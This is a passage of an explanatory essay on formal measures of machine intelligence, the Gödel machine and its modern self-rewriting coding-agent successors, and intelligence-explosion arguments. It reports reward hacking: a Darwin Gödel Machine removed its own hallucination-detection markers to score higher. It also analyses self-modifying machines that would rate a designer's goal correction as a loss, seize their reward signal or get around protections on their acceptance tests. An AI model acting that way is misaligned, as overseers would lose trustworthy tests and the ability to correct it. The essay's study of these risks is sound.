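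This is the main objection to universal intelligence, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge it. They point out that changing the machine alters each weight by at most a fixed factor, but this limit does little to keep agents' rankings from changing. If each machine needs at most *c* extra bits to run the other's programs, a weight can rise or fall by a factor of 2ᶜ. One agent is certain to stay ahead of another only if its score is more than 2²ᶜ times as high. In the example *c* is 4, so the generalist would have needed a 256-fold lead, but it had about a tenfold one. With a translation program of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen typed characters, the lead would have to be about 10⁶⁰.

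The extreme case is Leike and Hutter's dogmatic machines, which can make AIXI follow almost any policy. AIXI has the highest score on any machine, so even a foolish policy gets the highest score on a machine that makes AIXI follow it.

Legg and Hutter respond by using only simple reference machines. They expected that switching between these machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and they found that natural choices of machine hardly affected the order of the simple agents they compared. That finding is easy to believe, because each of these agents can do nearly everything the one below it can, and an agent that does at least as well in every environment stays ahead under any weights. The ranking becomes unreliable in the comparisons people most want to make, between agents that are good at different things, such as a human and a language model.

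Legg also mentions the neuroscientist Peter Dayan's suggestion to let the agent keep its memory from one test environment to the next. A good learner could then adapt to whichever environments the machine gives the most weight. If the generalist learned to earn 1 in the third environment, now the most heavily weighted, it would score 0.289 and retake the lead. This seems promising, but it turns a sum over separate tests into one long test, and Legg didn't develop it.

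*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to success in decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula's weights. A partial answer is that only finitely many environments have programs below any given length, so if the weights are to add up to no more than 1, very complex environments must eventually get almost nothing. Some preference for simplicity is therefore unavoidable. But this doesn't explain why the weight should halve with each extra bit of program length, or which short programs should come first.

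Some critics have also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats any other when all possible problems count equally. The theorem doesn't apply here because the formula weights problems unequally.

### Incomputable, and mostly about other worlds

Nobody can calculate an agent's score exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed. Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, not a test, and compare it to the definition of randomness. An infinite sequence is random if it contains no pattern that could be used to compress it. Nobody can check for every pattern, so statisticians check for many. If they instead defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passes them all. Similarly, a bundle of programs written for common IQ questions might get a respectable IQ score and be useless at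 anything else.

A practical test would generate random programs, use them as environments and weight the results by program length. It would also need a computable measure of complexity, such as one that counts a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure in his C-Test, in which test-takers supply the missing letter in a sequence. For example, the sequence "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The C-Test gave reasonable results with human subjects, but it measures only prediction, not action. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to approximate the full measure. They cautioned that it is computable only in the limit, so building a practical test from it is "not straightforward".

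Most of the worlds in such a test would still have nothing to do with human life. Legg didn't mind, since he wanted to build powerful machines, not artificial humans. He recalled the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who had been sceptical about aircraft and, once they existed, refused to call what they did flying. Legg expected the everyday idea of intelligence to broaden the way the idea of flight had.

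This answers the complaint that the measure isn't human enough, but a more practical difficulty is that nobody knows where humans fall on the scale. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms, which they said was difficult to know without experiments. Until someone finds out, nobody can use the scale to say how far above humans a machine is.

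Genewein and colleagues suggest counting only tasks of current or future human interest, though a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. A less strict option is to choose a reference machine on which such tasks have short programs. That would make the score more relevant by building human interests into it, but Legg and Hutter had based their definition on computation so that it would not depend on any one culture or species. The measure therefore seems unable to be both fully neutral and fully relevant to human life.

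### Performance without understanding

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for human in conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. Both wanted to show that intelligent behaviour is possible without real intelligence or understanding.

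Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" how a machine gets its results. They argue that understanding has practical importance only if it measurably improves performance in some environment, in which case the score already reflects it. They treat consciousness, creativity and emotion the same way, without denying that these exist. Their formula treats every agent as if it were Block's table, because a policy is a list of what to do after each possible history.

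This seems the right approach for judging danger, because a machine that can outwit everyone is no safer if it lacks an inner life. But the reply works best for the ideal score, which covers every environment. A real test covers a limited number, and two machines with equal results may behave very differently in other environments. Knowing how a machine gets its answers therefore helps predict what it will do there.

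Another objection is that someone can be intelligent while achieving nothing, like a child who rushes through an IQ test to go out and play. Legg answers that we call an agent intelligent if some reasonable set-up brings its intelligence out, which for the child may mean offering a bribe. A machine might be harder to motivate, because if it had a goal other than the test's reward, it could score low until the testers discovered that goal.

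### Ability without good goals

In this framework an agent's only goal is to collect reward. Some critics say that such an agent is merely a powerful optimiser, because they think intelligent beings choose their own goals. Legg doubted that humans do so at the deepest level. He suggested that the wish to be a rock star, for example, may come from a biological drive for status, although he noted that such explanations are controversial. He thought a fixed goal was probably a good idea for machines, because "we want to be the ones defining" it.

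The physical universe contains no reward signal, so something has to interpret the state of the world as good or bad for the agent. Legg accepted that treating this as a separate goal system would be more accurate, but he made it part of the environment for convenience. He wrote that the framework would become meaningless if the agent controlled its own reward, because a perfect agent could give itself the maximum, like a person taking the perfect drug.

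The formula includes every computable rule for handing out reward. Some environments reward the agent for curing a disease and others for spreading it, and an agent needs to be good at both to score as high as possible. Harming bystanders lowers the score only in environments that penalize it. A high score is therefore evidence that a machine would be effective at pursuing whatever goal it was given, but not evidence that the goal is good.

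A low score doesn't mean a system is safe, either. A system that did nothing except design dangerous viruses would score as low as Deep Blue, because each can do only one kind of task.

### Levels of AGI

More recent scales compare machines directly with people. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed "Levels of AGI", a scheme from Google DeepMind with Legg among its co-authors. They reviewed nine definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. A definition should:

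- concern what a system can do and not how it does it;
- cover both breadth and quality of performance;
- require mental tasks, including learning new skills, but not physical ones;
- ask what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it;
- use tasks that people value in real life;
- mark stages along the way and not a single finish line.

The resulting table has one column for narrow systems and one for general systems, so Deep Blue can rank high in the first without counting as general. The table's examples are from 2023.

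| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | People paid to do small online tasks |
| 1: Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
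| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None; this would be ASI |

A general system has to reach the stated level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues didn't settle which tasks, or how many count as most. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of assumptions about AGI, calls the scheme "purportedly deflationary" because the scheme presents AGI as little more than a common language for comparing models. The scepticism seems justified, since someone has to decide which tasks people value, and that decision isn't neutral.

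Unlike the Legg–Hutter score, the scheme links ability to danger. Morris and colleagues expected the risks below Expert level to come mostly from how people use AI, and the risks at Expert level to include mass job losses. They placed most fears of human extinction at the top two levels, where a system might deceive its human overseers to achieve a badly specified goal. They also warned that the order in which a system gains skills matters, since great knowledge of chemistry could be dangerous without sound ethical reasoning.

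They rated autonomy separately, on a scale that runs from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully independent agent. More capable systems make greater autonomy workable, but designers can still choose to give a system less.

A September 2025 version of the scheme renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 to treating systems as either narrow or general, and proposed five levels of generality.

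*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), again co-authored by Legg, replaced the single rating with a profile of ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to a system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then work out what share of the people the system beats on each faculty. A system below the median on any of the ten would probably struggle with some things that most people can do. Good tests don't yet exist for several faculties, including attention and learning.

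Burnell and colleagues treat a system's alignment with human values as a "propensity", meaning what the system tends to do, which needs separate tests. The Legg–Hutter formula similarly separates ability from goals.

A profile based on percentiles also can't distinguish between systems that beat everyone in the sample. A machine slightly better than the best human would get the same score as one a thousand times better. This was one of Legg and Hutter's reasons for avoiding an IQ-style scale.

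### How high the bar for superintelligence is

Genewein and colleagues combined the two approaches in their June 2026 report, *From AGI to ASI*. They use the idea of a continuous scale to justify rough definitions, arguing that the exact thresholds matter less than the large gap between them. They don't try to calculate Legg–Hutter scores.

AGI, as they define it, performs about as well as a median human on most cognitive tasks, which corresponds to Level 2 in the 2023 scheme. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things already, because abilities develop unevenly. ASI outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that matter to people. A system at expert level on a broad range of tasks, but no higher, would fall between AGI and ASI. Universal AI, defined by AIXI, is the theoretical endpoint, which ever more powerful ASIs could approach but never reach.

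To make the bar for ASI concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. An ASI would reliably do better within a year. The experts may use only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Without this limit, the bar would rise as tools improved, and in the extreme case the experts could build an ASI to solve the problem for them.

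Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI as a system to which adding a large group of humans makes virtually no difference in general intelligence. They rejected this definition partly because it could lead people to conclude wrongly that humans would be obsolete, when humans would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

Their bar for superintelligence is much higher than the one in "Levels of AGI". A machine slightly better than the best individual human at every cognitive task would be an ASI under that 2023 scheme, but one copy might lose to a large research organisation. The higher bar seems more useful for thinking about danger, since organisations and governments would have to keep such a machine under control.

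Nobody can run the comparison as described, so in practice people would have to judge a system by its results, such as whether it solves problems that have defeated whole research fields. AI has already done this in some fields. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-built proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. But their definition requires this level of performance in virtually every domain, and they judged that current models, though superhuman in many respects, were not yet general enough even for AGI.

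## The Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself when it has a proof

The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003), can rewrite even the part of itself that looks for improvements, as long as it has a proof that the rewrite is useful. AIXI, by contrast, never changes how it chooses, and even AIXI*tl*, the computable version, always searches the same way. Schmidhuber named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

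### The parts of the machine

The machine has a single life, made up of small time steps. From the first step it runs two programs side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world and may do so badly. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for better software for the whole machine, including the proof searcher.

The proof searcher starts from axioms, statements that it takes as given. They describe:

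- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the contents of memory;
- costs and rewards, such as the time an instruction takes or the penalty when a robot bumps into an obstacle;
- whatever the designers know about the environment, which may be no more than that its probabilities are computable;
- the software the machine starts with;
- the utility function, a formula for how good a future is, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life;
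- the usual rules of arithmetic, logic and probability.

A program can contain a complete description of itself without paradox, since a program can print its own code.

The searcher tries small programs that generate proofs, and gives the shorter ones more running time. These programs can extend a proof only in a few permitted ways, such as adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something the machine has just read in its own memory, so they can't add an invalid step. Along with the proof, each program writes a candidate piece of new code.

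The search succeeds when the last line of a proof is what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. It compares two futures that begin at the same moment *t*:

```
u(start the new code at time t)  >  u(carry on with the old code at time t)
```

Here *u* is the utility function. The moment *t* has to be slightly in the future, because checking the proof takes time. If the check finishes early enough, the machine waits until *t* and then switches to the new code. That code can overwrite the problem solver, the axioms and the proof searcher, but not the clock or the incoming data, which the hardware controls.

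### One rewrite, step by step

For example, the machine might earn one unit of reward for each record it looks up in a sorted list of 1,000. Its current routine reads from the top until it finds the right record, which takes about 500 steps on average. The candidate code starts in the middle and discards half of the remaining list at each step, so it needs at most ten steps. If the machine has 10 million steps left, the old routine will look up about 20,000 records and the new one at least a million. Installing the new code might take 5,000 steps, enough for 500 of the faster lookups.

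The machine only has to prove which future is better, not calculate these totals. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. It may be easy to prove that this rewrite is worth the negligible time it takes, without calculating the exact gain.

But the proof must account for everything the old code might do later, including finding an even better rewrite. In the lookup example, the argument would be that the new code doesn't change the proof searcher, so the machine can still find the better rewrite later and will run faster until then.

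### Why switching beats waiting

According to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, whenever the machine adopts a rewrite, switching to it has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find another rewrite. The theorem covers any utility function that can be written formally, provided that the axioms are consistent.

The proof takes only a few lines. "Carry on with the old code" includes all the rewrites that the old code would later find and adopt, so the target theorem already accounts for them. Suppose a rewrite would raise expected utility from 100 to 110 but delete the proof searcher, and the old code would soon find a different rewrite worth 150. Carrying on is then worth nearly 150, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false. A simpler program that accepted every improvement would have stayed at 110, because it would have deleted the proof searcher it needed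 to find the better rewrite.

For the same reason, the machine needs no separate method for improving how it improves itself. The utility of a rewrite already includes its effect on later rewrites.

The theorem shows that a rewrite is "globally optimal" only relative to the alternatives this particular proof searcher would have found in the time available, and those may be far from the best possible code. It doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. It follows almost directly from the definition of a target theorem, so nearly all the difficulty lies in finding the proofs.

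The condition on the axioms also looks too weak for real-world use, because consistent axioms can be false. If one axiom is that a memory chip never fails, the machine can correctly derive and install a rewrite that ruins it when the chip fails. Schmidhuber suggests describing the hardware with probabilities, since all physical devices make errors. But someone would then have to specify the error rates correctly, because they would be axioms too.

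### Comparison with AIXI

AIXI has unlimited computing power and so would gain nothing from faster code. A Gödel machine runs on ordinary hardware, and its utility function takes into account the computing resources used by every calculation, including the search for proofs. It also allows a wider choice of goals. AIXI maximises expected reward, whereas a Gödel machine could be designed, for example, to make the worst case as good as possible.

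No program can compute AIXI, but a Gödel machine can use AIXI*tl* as its first problem solver. Before acting, AIXI*tl* examines every proof up to some maximum length, and each extra bit of length roughly doubles the work. Hutter's analysis treats this set-up time as a constant, and Schmidhuber points out that such constants typically slow a program down by a factor far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine could end the set-up early. If its axioms imply that pressing a lever repeatedly earns the maximum reward, a short proof shows that it should abandon the set-up and start pressing.

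That example is very convenient, however. In general, the Gödel machine's first proof searcher has a large constant of its own. If the program that generates the required proof is 100 bits long, the searcher may take around 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, times as long as that program to produce the proof. The machine may be able to speed up the search after its first rewrite, but it has to find that rewrite with the original searcher.

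### Improvements it can't prove

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some useful rewrites may therefore have no proof that they are useful, and others may have proofs too long for the machine to find in its lifetime. The machine makes neither kind of rewrite. Schmidhuber says that humans can't do much about such cases either.

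This reply isn't convincing, because people make useful changes without proof all the time, by trying something and seeing whether it works. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to an AI system that writes software. The tool might help, or it might interfere with a system set up to work differently. In practice nobody could prove which, but an afternoon of testing could give a fairly good answer.

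### The Löbian obstacle

Proof also causes trouble when a machine has to rely on its successor's proofs, because of Löb's theorem, which is described in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020). If a logical system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. For example, a system that could prove "if 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 = 2" could also prove that 1 = 2. A consistent system therefore can't prove, as a general rule, that everything it proves is true.

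Now suppose that a machine is considering a successor that uses the same logic. The machine can't prove that whatever the successor proves is true, so it can't conclude that the successor's actions will be good just because the successor acts only on what it has proved. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle. A machine can vouch for a successor with a weaker logic, but in a long line of successors the logic would keep getting weaker. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that a machine rewriting its own code has the same difficulty, because it can't even confirm that its present reasoning is sound.

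The argument for the faster lookup routine had this gap. Keeping the proof searcher helps only if the rewrites it finds later are good, and the machine can expect that mainly because it will have proved them good. Schmidhuber's theorem still holds, because it assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent and doesn't require the machine to prove it. The obstacle limits which target theorems the machine can prove from those axioms.

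It doesn't block them all. Code that presses a lever forever for the maximum reward contains no proof searcher, so the machine has no later proofs to account for, and no other future could be better. The easiest rewrites to justify may therefore be the ones that end self-improvement. Schmidhuber accepted that such rewrites could be optimal, and mentioned in *2006* (2007) that even a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher can satisfy the theorem.

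Several authors have looked for ways around the obstacle. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. The same paper suggests letting the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean barring it from rewriting some of its code. That may be sensible, but it gives up the Gödel machine's distinctive feature, the ability to rewrite any part of itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent because of the obstacle, and proposes two replacements that avoid it.

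*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* questions the value of proof. Any proof about the real world rests on assumed probabilities, so its conclusion is no more reliable than a statistical estimate, and AI's recent successes have come from statistics, not logic. This is a good reason to build other kinds of machine, but it doesn't remove the obstacle for a machine that requires proof. It also takes away much of the certainty that made such a machine attractive.

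### Keeping the original goal

A common worry about self-modifying machines is that their goals will drift. In his list of frequently asked questions, Schmidhuber addressed one version of this worry, that the machine could install a "bogus" utility function that promises huge rewards for nothing. He answered that it couldn't, because the change has to be worthwhile according to the present utility function, and a fake promise is worthless by that standard.

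Requiring a proof before each rewrite protects the original goal as long as the axioms are true, but the machine can still change the utility function stored in its memory. Suppose an outsider offers it resources if it also adopts one of the outsider's aims. If the deal is a gain under the original function, the machine may change its utility function. Its later behaviour could then surprise people who had read only the first version, even though every change had served the original goal.

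This is reassuring only if the first goal is a good one, because the design protects whatever goal the machine starts with, including one that needs correcting. Suppose the designers reward a machine for each complaint it closes, and later realise they should have rewarded it for solving customers' problems. The machine will judge their correction by the number of complaints closed, and will probably rate it as a loss. Meanwhile, every rewrite makes it better at closing complaints.

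The standard utility function also has a loophole. It adds up reward signals, which reach the machine from outside. The new code can't write fake rewards into the memory reserved for incoming data, but a robot can interfere with whatever sends the rewards. Although the design rules out a fake utility function, the machine still has AIXI's incentive to seize the reward signal.

Schmidhuber also imagines a machine with a 100-year life that proves it is worthwhile to spend ten years building itself faster hardware, then does so using the physical resources around it. The design doesn't restrict whose resources the machine may use. If the designers want it to leave other people's property alone, they have to include that in the utility function.

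### Testing instead of proving

Today's systems named after the Gödel machine rewrite themselves without requiring a proof. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a company page about one of them, calls the proof requirement "an impractical assumption". *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that a feasible implementation remained elusive until powerful agents built on language models arrived. The new systems are mostly coding agents, each made up of a language model and the software that gives it instructions, tools and a way of working. They rewrite this software but don't change the model.

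The Darwin Gödel Machine, built by Zhang and colleagues, starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks, ten at first and up to 200 for the best performers. It keeps every new agent that works and can still edit code, even if its score has dropped. This mattered because the line that led to the best agent included two temporary drops in score.

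Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The changes were ones a good engineer might make, such as having the agent replace a few lines instead of a whole file, or make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. The benefit wasn't limited to the original model, since the same changes raised the score of a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%.

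An agent that scores well may still produce weak descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 design co-authored by Schmidhuber, therefore rates each agent on its own results combined with those of its descendants. If an agent solves 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 14 of 40, the family's rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. An agent that solves only 5 of 10 but whose descendants solve 25 of 40 has a rate of 60%, and is more likely to be chosen for the next rewrite. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between this estimate and the best later result in the family was 0.78, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin machine's measure.

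*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept this way of choosing agents but gave each agent more evidence. The Darwin and Huxley machines show an agent one failed attempt at a time. The Mendel machine can also show an agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, to reveal a recurring weakness, or another family's attempt at a task the agent failed. The table gives each system's results on SWE-bench Verified.

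| System | Language model | Tasks | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Up to 200 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Huxley | GPT-5 for rewriting, GPT-5 mini for tasks | 60 | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 | 68.3% | 78.3% |

The rows aren't a fair comparison, since the later systems started with better language models. In direct comparisons using the same models, the Huxley machine's best agent solved 34 of the 60 tasks in one and the Darwin machine's solved 32, while in another the Mendel machine's solved 47 and the Huxley machine's solved 44. The differences are small, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran too few repetitions to know how much the results vary. The evidence from Polyglot is stronger, since the Mendel machine raised a score there from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley machine reached 77.9%. When Liu and colleagues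 moved the Polyglot agents to a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, the Mendel agent improved on the starting score of 16.7% by ten points, while the Huxley agent scored slightly below it.

Wang and colleagues call their system an approximation of the Gödel machine and support this with a theorem. If the system knew exactly how good the best agent in each family would eventually become, it could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. But the theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests can start afresh each time, and that proofs use no resources. Schmidhuber's original machine had a single life in which every step counted, including the steps spent on proofs. The real system also has only estimates, and the theorem doesn't show how much worse the system does when they are wrong.

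### Gamed tests and lost guarantees

A test score is a stand-in for what the designers want, so a system can raise the score without doing the job. Zhang and colleagues tried using the Darwin machine to reduce hallucination, which is when a language model makes things up. The system learned to remove its own hallucination-detection markers to get higher scores, according to both the paper and *Darwin Godel Machine*, an online course page. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents, but a more powerful system that disabled its detectors to raise its score could do a lot of damage without malice.

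One response is to hide the test. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes AIDE², a system that keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. Another is to improve the test along with the agents. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, warn that a fixed test can become too easy or open to gaming. Their system freezes an automated judge for a while, uses it to score the agents, and replaces it if a rival judge does better on examples with known answers. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, adding an evolving code reviewer raised the share of unseen tasks solved from 75.0% to 82.1%.

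In their work on scientific papers, one automated reviewer accepted 64% of an AI writer's papers and another accepted 1%. The lenient reviewer, which had evolved against a fixed benchmark, also accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. Iacob and colleagues got a more even-handed reviewer by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier one had accepted. The evolving reviewers are still tested against a fixed set of human decisions, so the system still depends partly on fixed tests.

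Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, worked out how much of the original guarantee can be recovered through testing. Their method sets a limit, say 5%, on the chance of *ever* accepting a change that isn't an improvement, and divides it among all future tests, with 2.5% for the first, 0.83% for the second, 0.42% for the third and so on. In a small demonstration with an image classifier, the system made fresh comparisons and counted those in which the old and new versions differed. The first proposed change won 3,941 and lost 954, so the system adopted it. The second had looked slightly better in development but won 401 and lost 405, so the system rejected it.

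This is a real guarantee, but a much weaker one than Schmidhuber's. A target theorem covers the machine's whole future, including the rewrites it would otherwise have found, whereas this guarantee covers only the average score on a chosen test. It therefore allows rare disasters as long as the average improves, and Wu and colleagues say it can't repair a badly chosen objective.

It also requires a part of the system that the machine can't rewrite. If a change could alter the test data or the acceptance rule, the 5% limit would be meaningless. The Darwin machine similarly can't edit its archive or its rule for choosing parents, though *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes newer systems, such as Hyperagents, that can edit their own procedure for making changes. In theory, Schmidhuber's machine could safely rewrite even its proof searcher, because every rewrite needed a proof first. Without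 proofs, designers who want to keep control of the standard for accepting changes have to prevent the machine from altering it, and a more capable machine may be better at getting around that protection.

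## Whether intelligence can explode, and how far

A machine that improves itself may soon run out of improvements, or it may get better at finding them. The British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that sufficiently intelligent machines would keep getting better at finding improvements, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. Solomonoff, Schmidhuber and Hutter all took up the idea. Hutter found it surprisingly hard to say what would explode.

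### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an explosion that left human intelligence far behind. *Technological Singularity*, an essay by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, quotes the passage along with Good's forecast that someone would probably build the machine within the twentieth century. Good called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

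"Unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that can design a better one may still take a long time to do so. Suppose each generation of machines is 10% better at design than the one before, and the first takes a year to produce. If each new generation also needs 20% more design work, it takes about 9% longer than the last, and the tenth takes more than twice as long as the first. The machines keep improving, but more and more slowly. If the work grows by only 5% each time, each generation takes slightly less time than the last, and infinitely many would arrive within 22 years.

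So the argument depends on whether ability grows faster than difficulty, and Good offered no figures for either. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, published by the think tank IEET, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel point out that Good was more concerned with how the explosion would begin than with how fast or how far it would go.

### Solomonoff's equations

Solomonoff did offer figures. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected that within about ten years of building a machine with human-level ability in fields such as mathematics and computer science, people would have ten thousand copies, enough to match the world's computer scientists. From then on, two equations describe what happens:

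```
dc/dt = R · x            d(ln x)/dt = A · c
```

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and *x* is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on artificial scientists, and at the starting price *R* = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole starting community in a year. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double *x* every four years. More scientists lower the price of computing, so the same spending then buys more artificial scientists.

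For any positive *R*, the community becomes infinite in a finite time. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.6 years if *R* is 1, 11.1 years if it is 0.1 and 21.5 years if it is 0.01, so spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long. He thought an *R* of 0.1 was realistic. In 1985 he guessed that hardware to match one human brain cost $10 million, so matching ten thousand brains would cost $100 billion. He expected the cost of matching ten thousand to fall to $100 million in forty years, when spending $10 million a year would give an *R* of 0.1.

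In that case the community takes more than five years to double. It reaches ten times its original size about 14 months before the infinite point, and a hundred times only six weeks before. Nearly all the growth therefore comes at the end, where the equations are least believable. Solomonoff himself wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down, and that his own infinity depended on computing continuing to get cheaper through technologies nobody had yet discovered. He claimed only a growth factor of at least 100, and asked readers to imagine relativity, aircraft, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year.

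In Solomonoff's equations, the number of scientists grows because they get cheaper, but none of them gets cleverer. He added as an afterthought that one large machine might do far better than many separate scientists, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, but he didn't include this in the model.

### Fast minds and slow observers

A popular version of the argument relies on speed alone. Suppose researchers take two years to double the speed of computers and are then replaced by programs running on those computers. After the first doubling the programs work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. After ten doublings the computers are 1,024 times faster and a day and a half of the four years remains, and after twenty doublings two minutes remain.

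In a 2012 article replying to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hutter asked what such an explosion would look like to those inside and outside it. The insiders are software minds living in a virtual world. As their computers get faster, they and their world speed up too. By their own clocks every doubling still takes two years of work, and four of our years contain an endless amount of their time. They would experience progress at an ordinary pace, but the physical world would seem to slow down tremendously, as Genewein and colleagues put it in summarising this scenario. At 1,024 times human speed, an insider would wait 17 hours for a human to answer a question in what we would call a minute.

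The outsiders, who are ordinary humans, would see technology advance faster and faster for a while, and then no longer be able to follow it. Hutter argued that they couldn't recognise the later stages as intelligence, because a fully compressed message looks like random noise to anyone who can't decode it. The insiders would notice nothing unusual, so neither group would see intelligence explode.

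Hutter therefore separated a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If an agent and its environment both run a thousand times faster, the agent takes the same actions and gets the same rewards, so its universal intelligence score doesn't change. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think before each action and may choose better. If only the environment speeds up, the agent does worse. Extra computing power makes a virtual society more intelligent only if its members use it to think, rather than to enlarge or speed up their world.

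The distinction is real, but it is little reason for the outsiders to feel safe, because an opponent no wiser than a human but a thousand times faster could do nearly three years of preparation for each of our days. Genewein and colleagues think it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, amounted to superintelligence.

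The source of the computing power also matters. In an inward explosion, the insiders get more and more computation out of a fixed amount of matter, and outsiders could live beside them peacefully. In an outward explosion, the insiders turn more and more matter into computers, including the matter outsiders live on, so the outsiders may not survive to observe much of it. The insiders have a motive to expand, since more computing power would support more minds and richer simulations. Hutter also thought that an individual life might lose much of its value in a society where anyone can be copied, and that death may be almost no loss there if a perfect backup exists.

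Physics rules out infinite growth in either direction. Inward growth is limited by how fast matter can compute and how much information fits into a given space. Outward growth can't spread faster than light, so doubling the time available increases the reachable volume at most eightfold. But these limits are so far from present technology that they are little help in predicting what happens in the first few decades.

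### A ceiling on intelligence

If AIXI has the highest possible score, intelligence on that scale cannot grow without limit. Hutter illustrated this limit with chess. A perfect player never turns a won position into a draw or a drawn one into a loss, so more intelligence would not improve its results.

Changing the scale can make the explosion reappear. If a score *t* approaches a ceiling of 1, then 1/(1 − *t*) grows without limit. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000. Hutter pointed out that this singularity comes only from the change of scale, because no agent has earned any more reward than before.

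He then countered his own argument by suggesting that humans may be so far below the ceiling that it makes no difference to them. Chess supports this point too. Today's best programs don't play perfectly, and Genewein and colleagues doubt that even a superintelligence could play provably perfect chess, but the human world champion has no realistic chance against these programs. Nobody knows whether humans are as far below the ceiling in general, because nobody has worked out where they fall on the Legg–Hutter scale.

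The upper bound on intelligence rules out infinite intelligence but has little bearing on whether machines could become dangerous. To be dangerous, a machine only needs to be much more intelligent than humans, and the boundedness argument gives no reason to think this is impossible.

### Does history accelerate?

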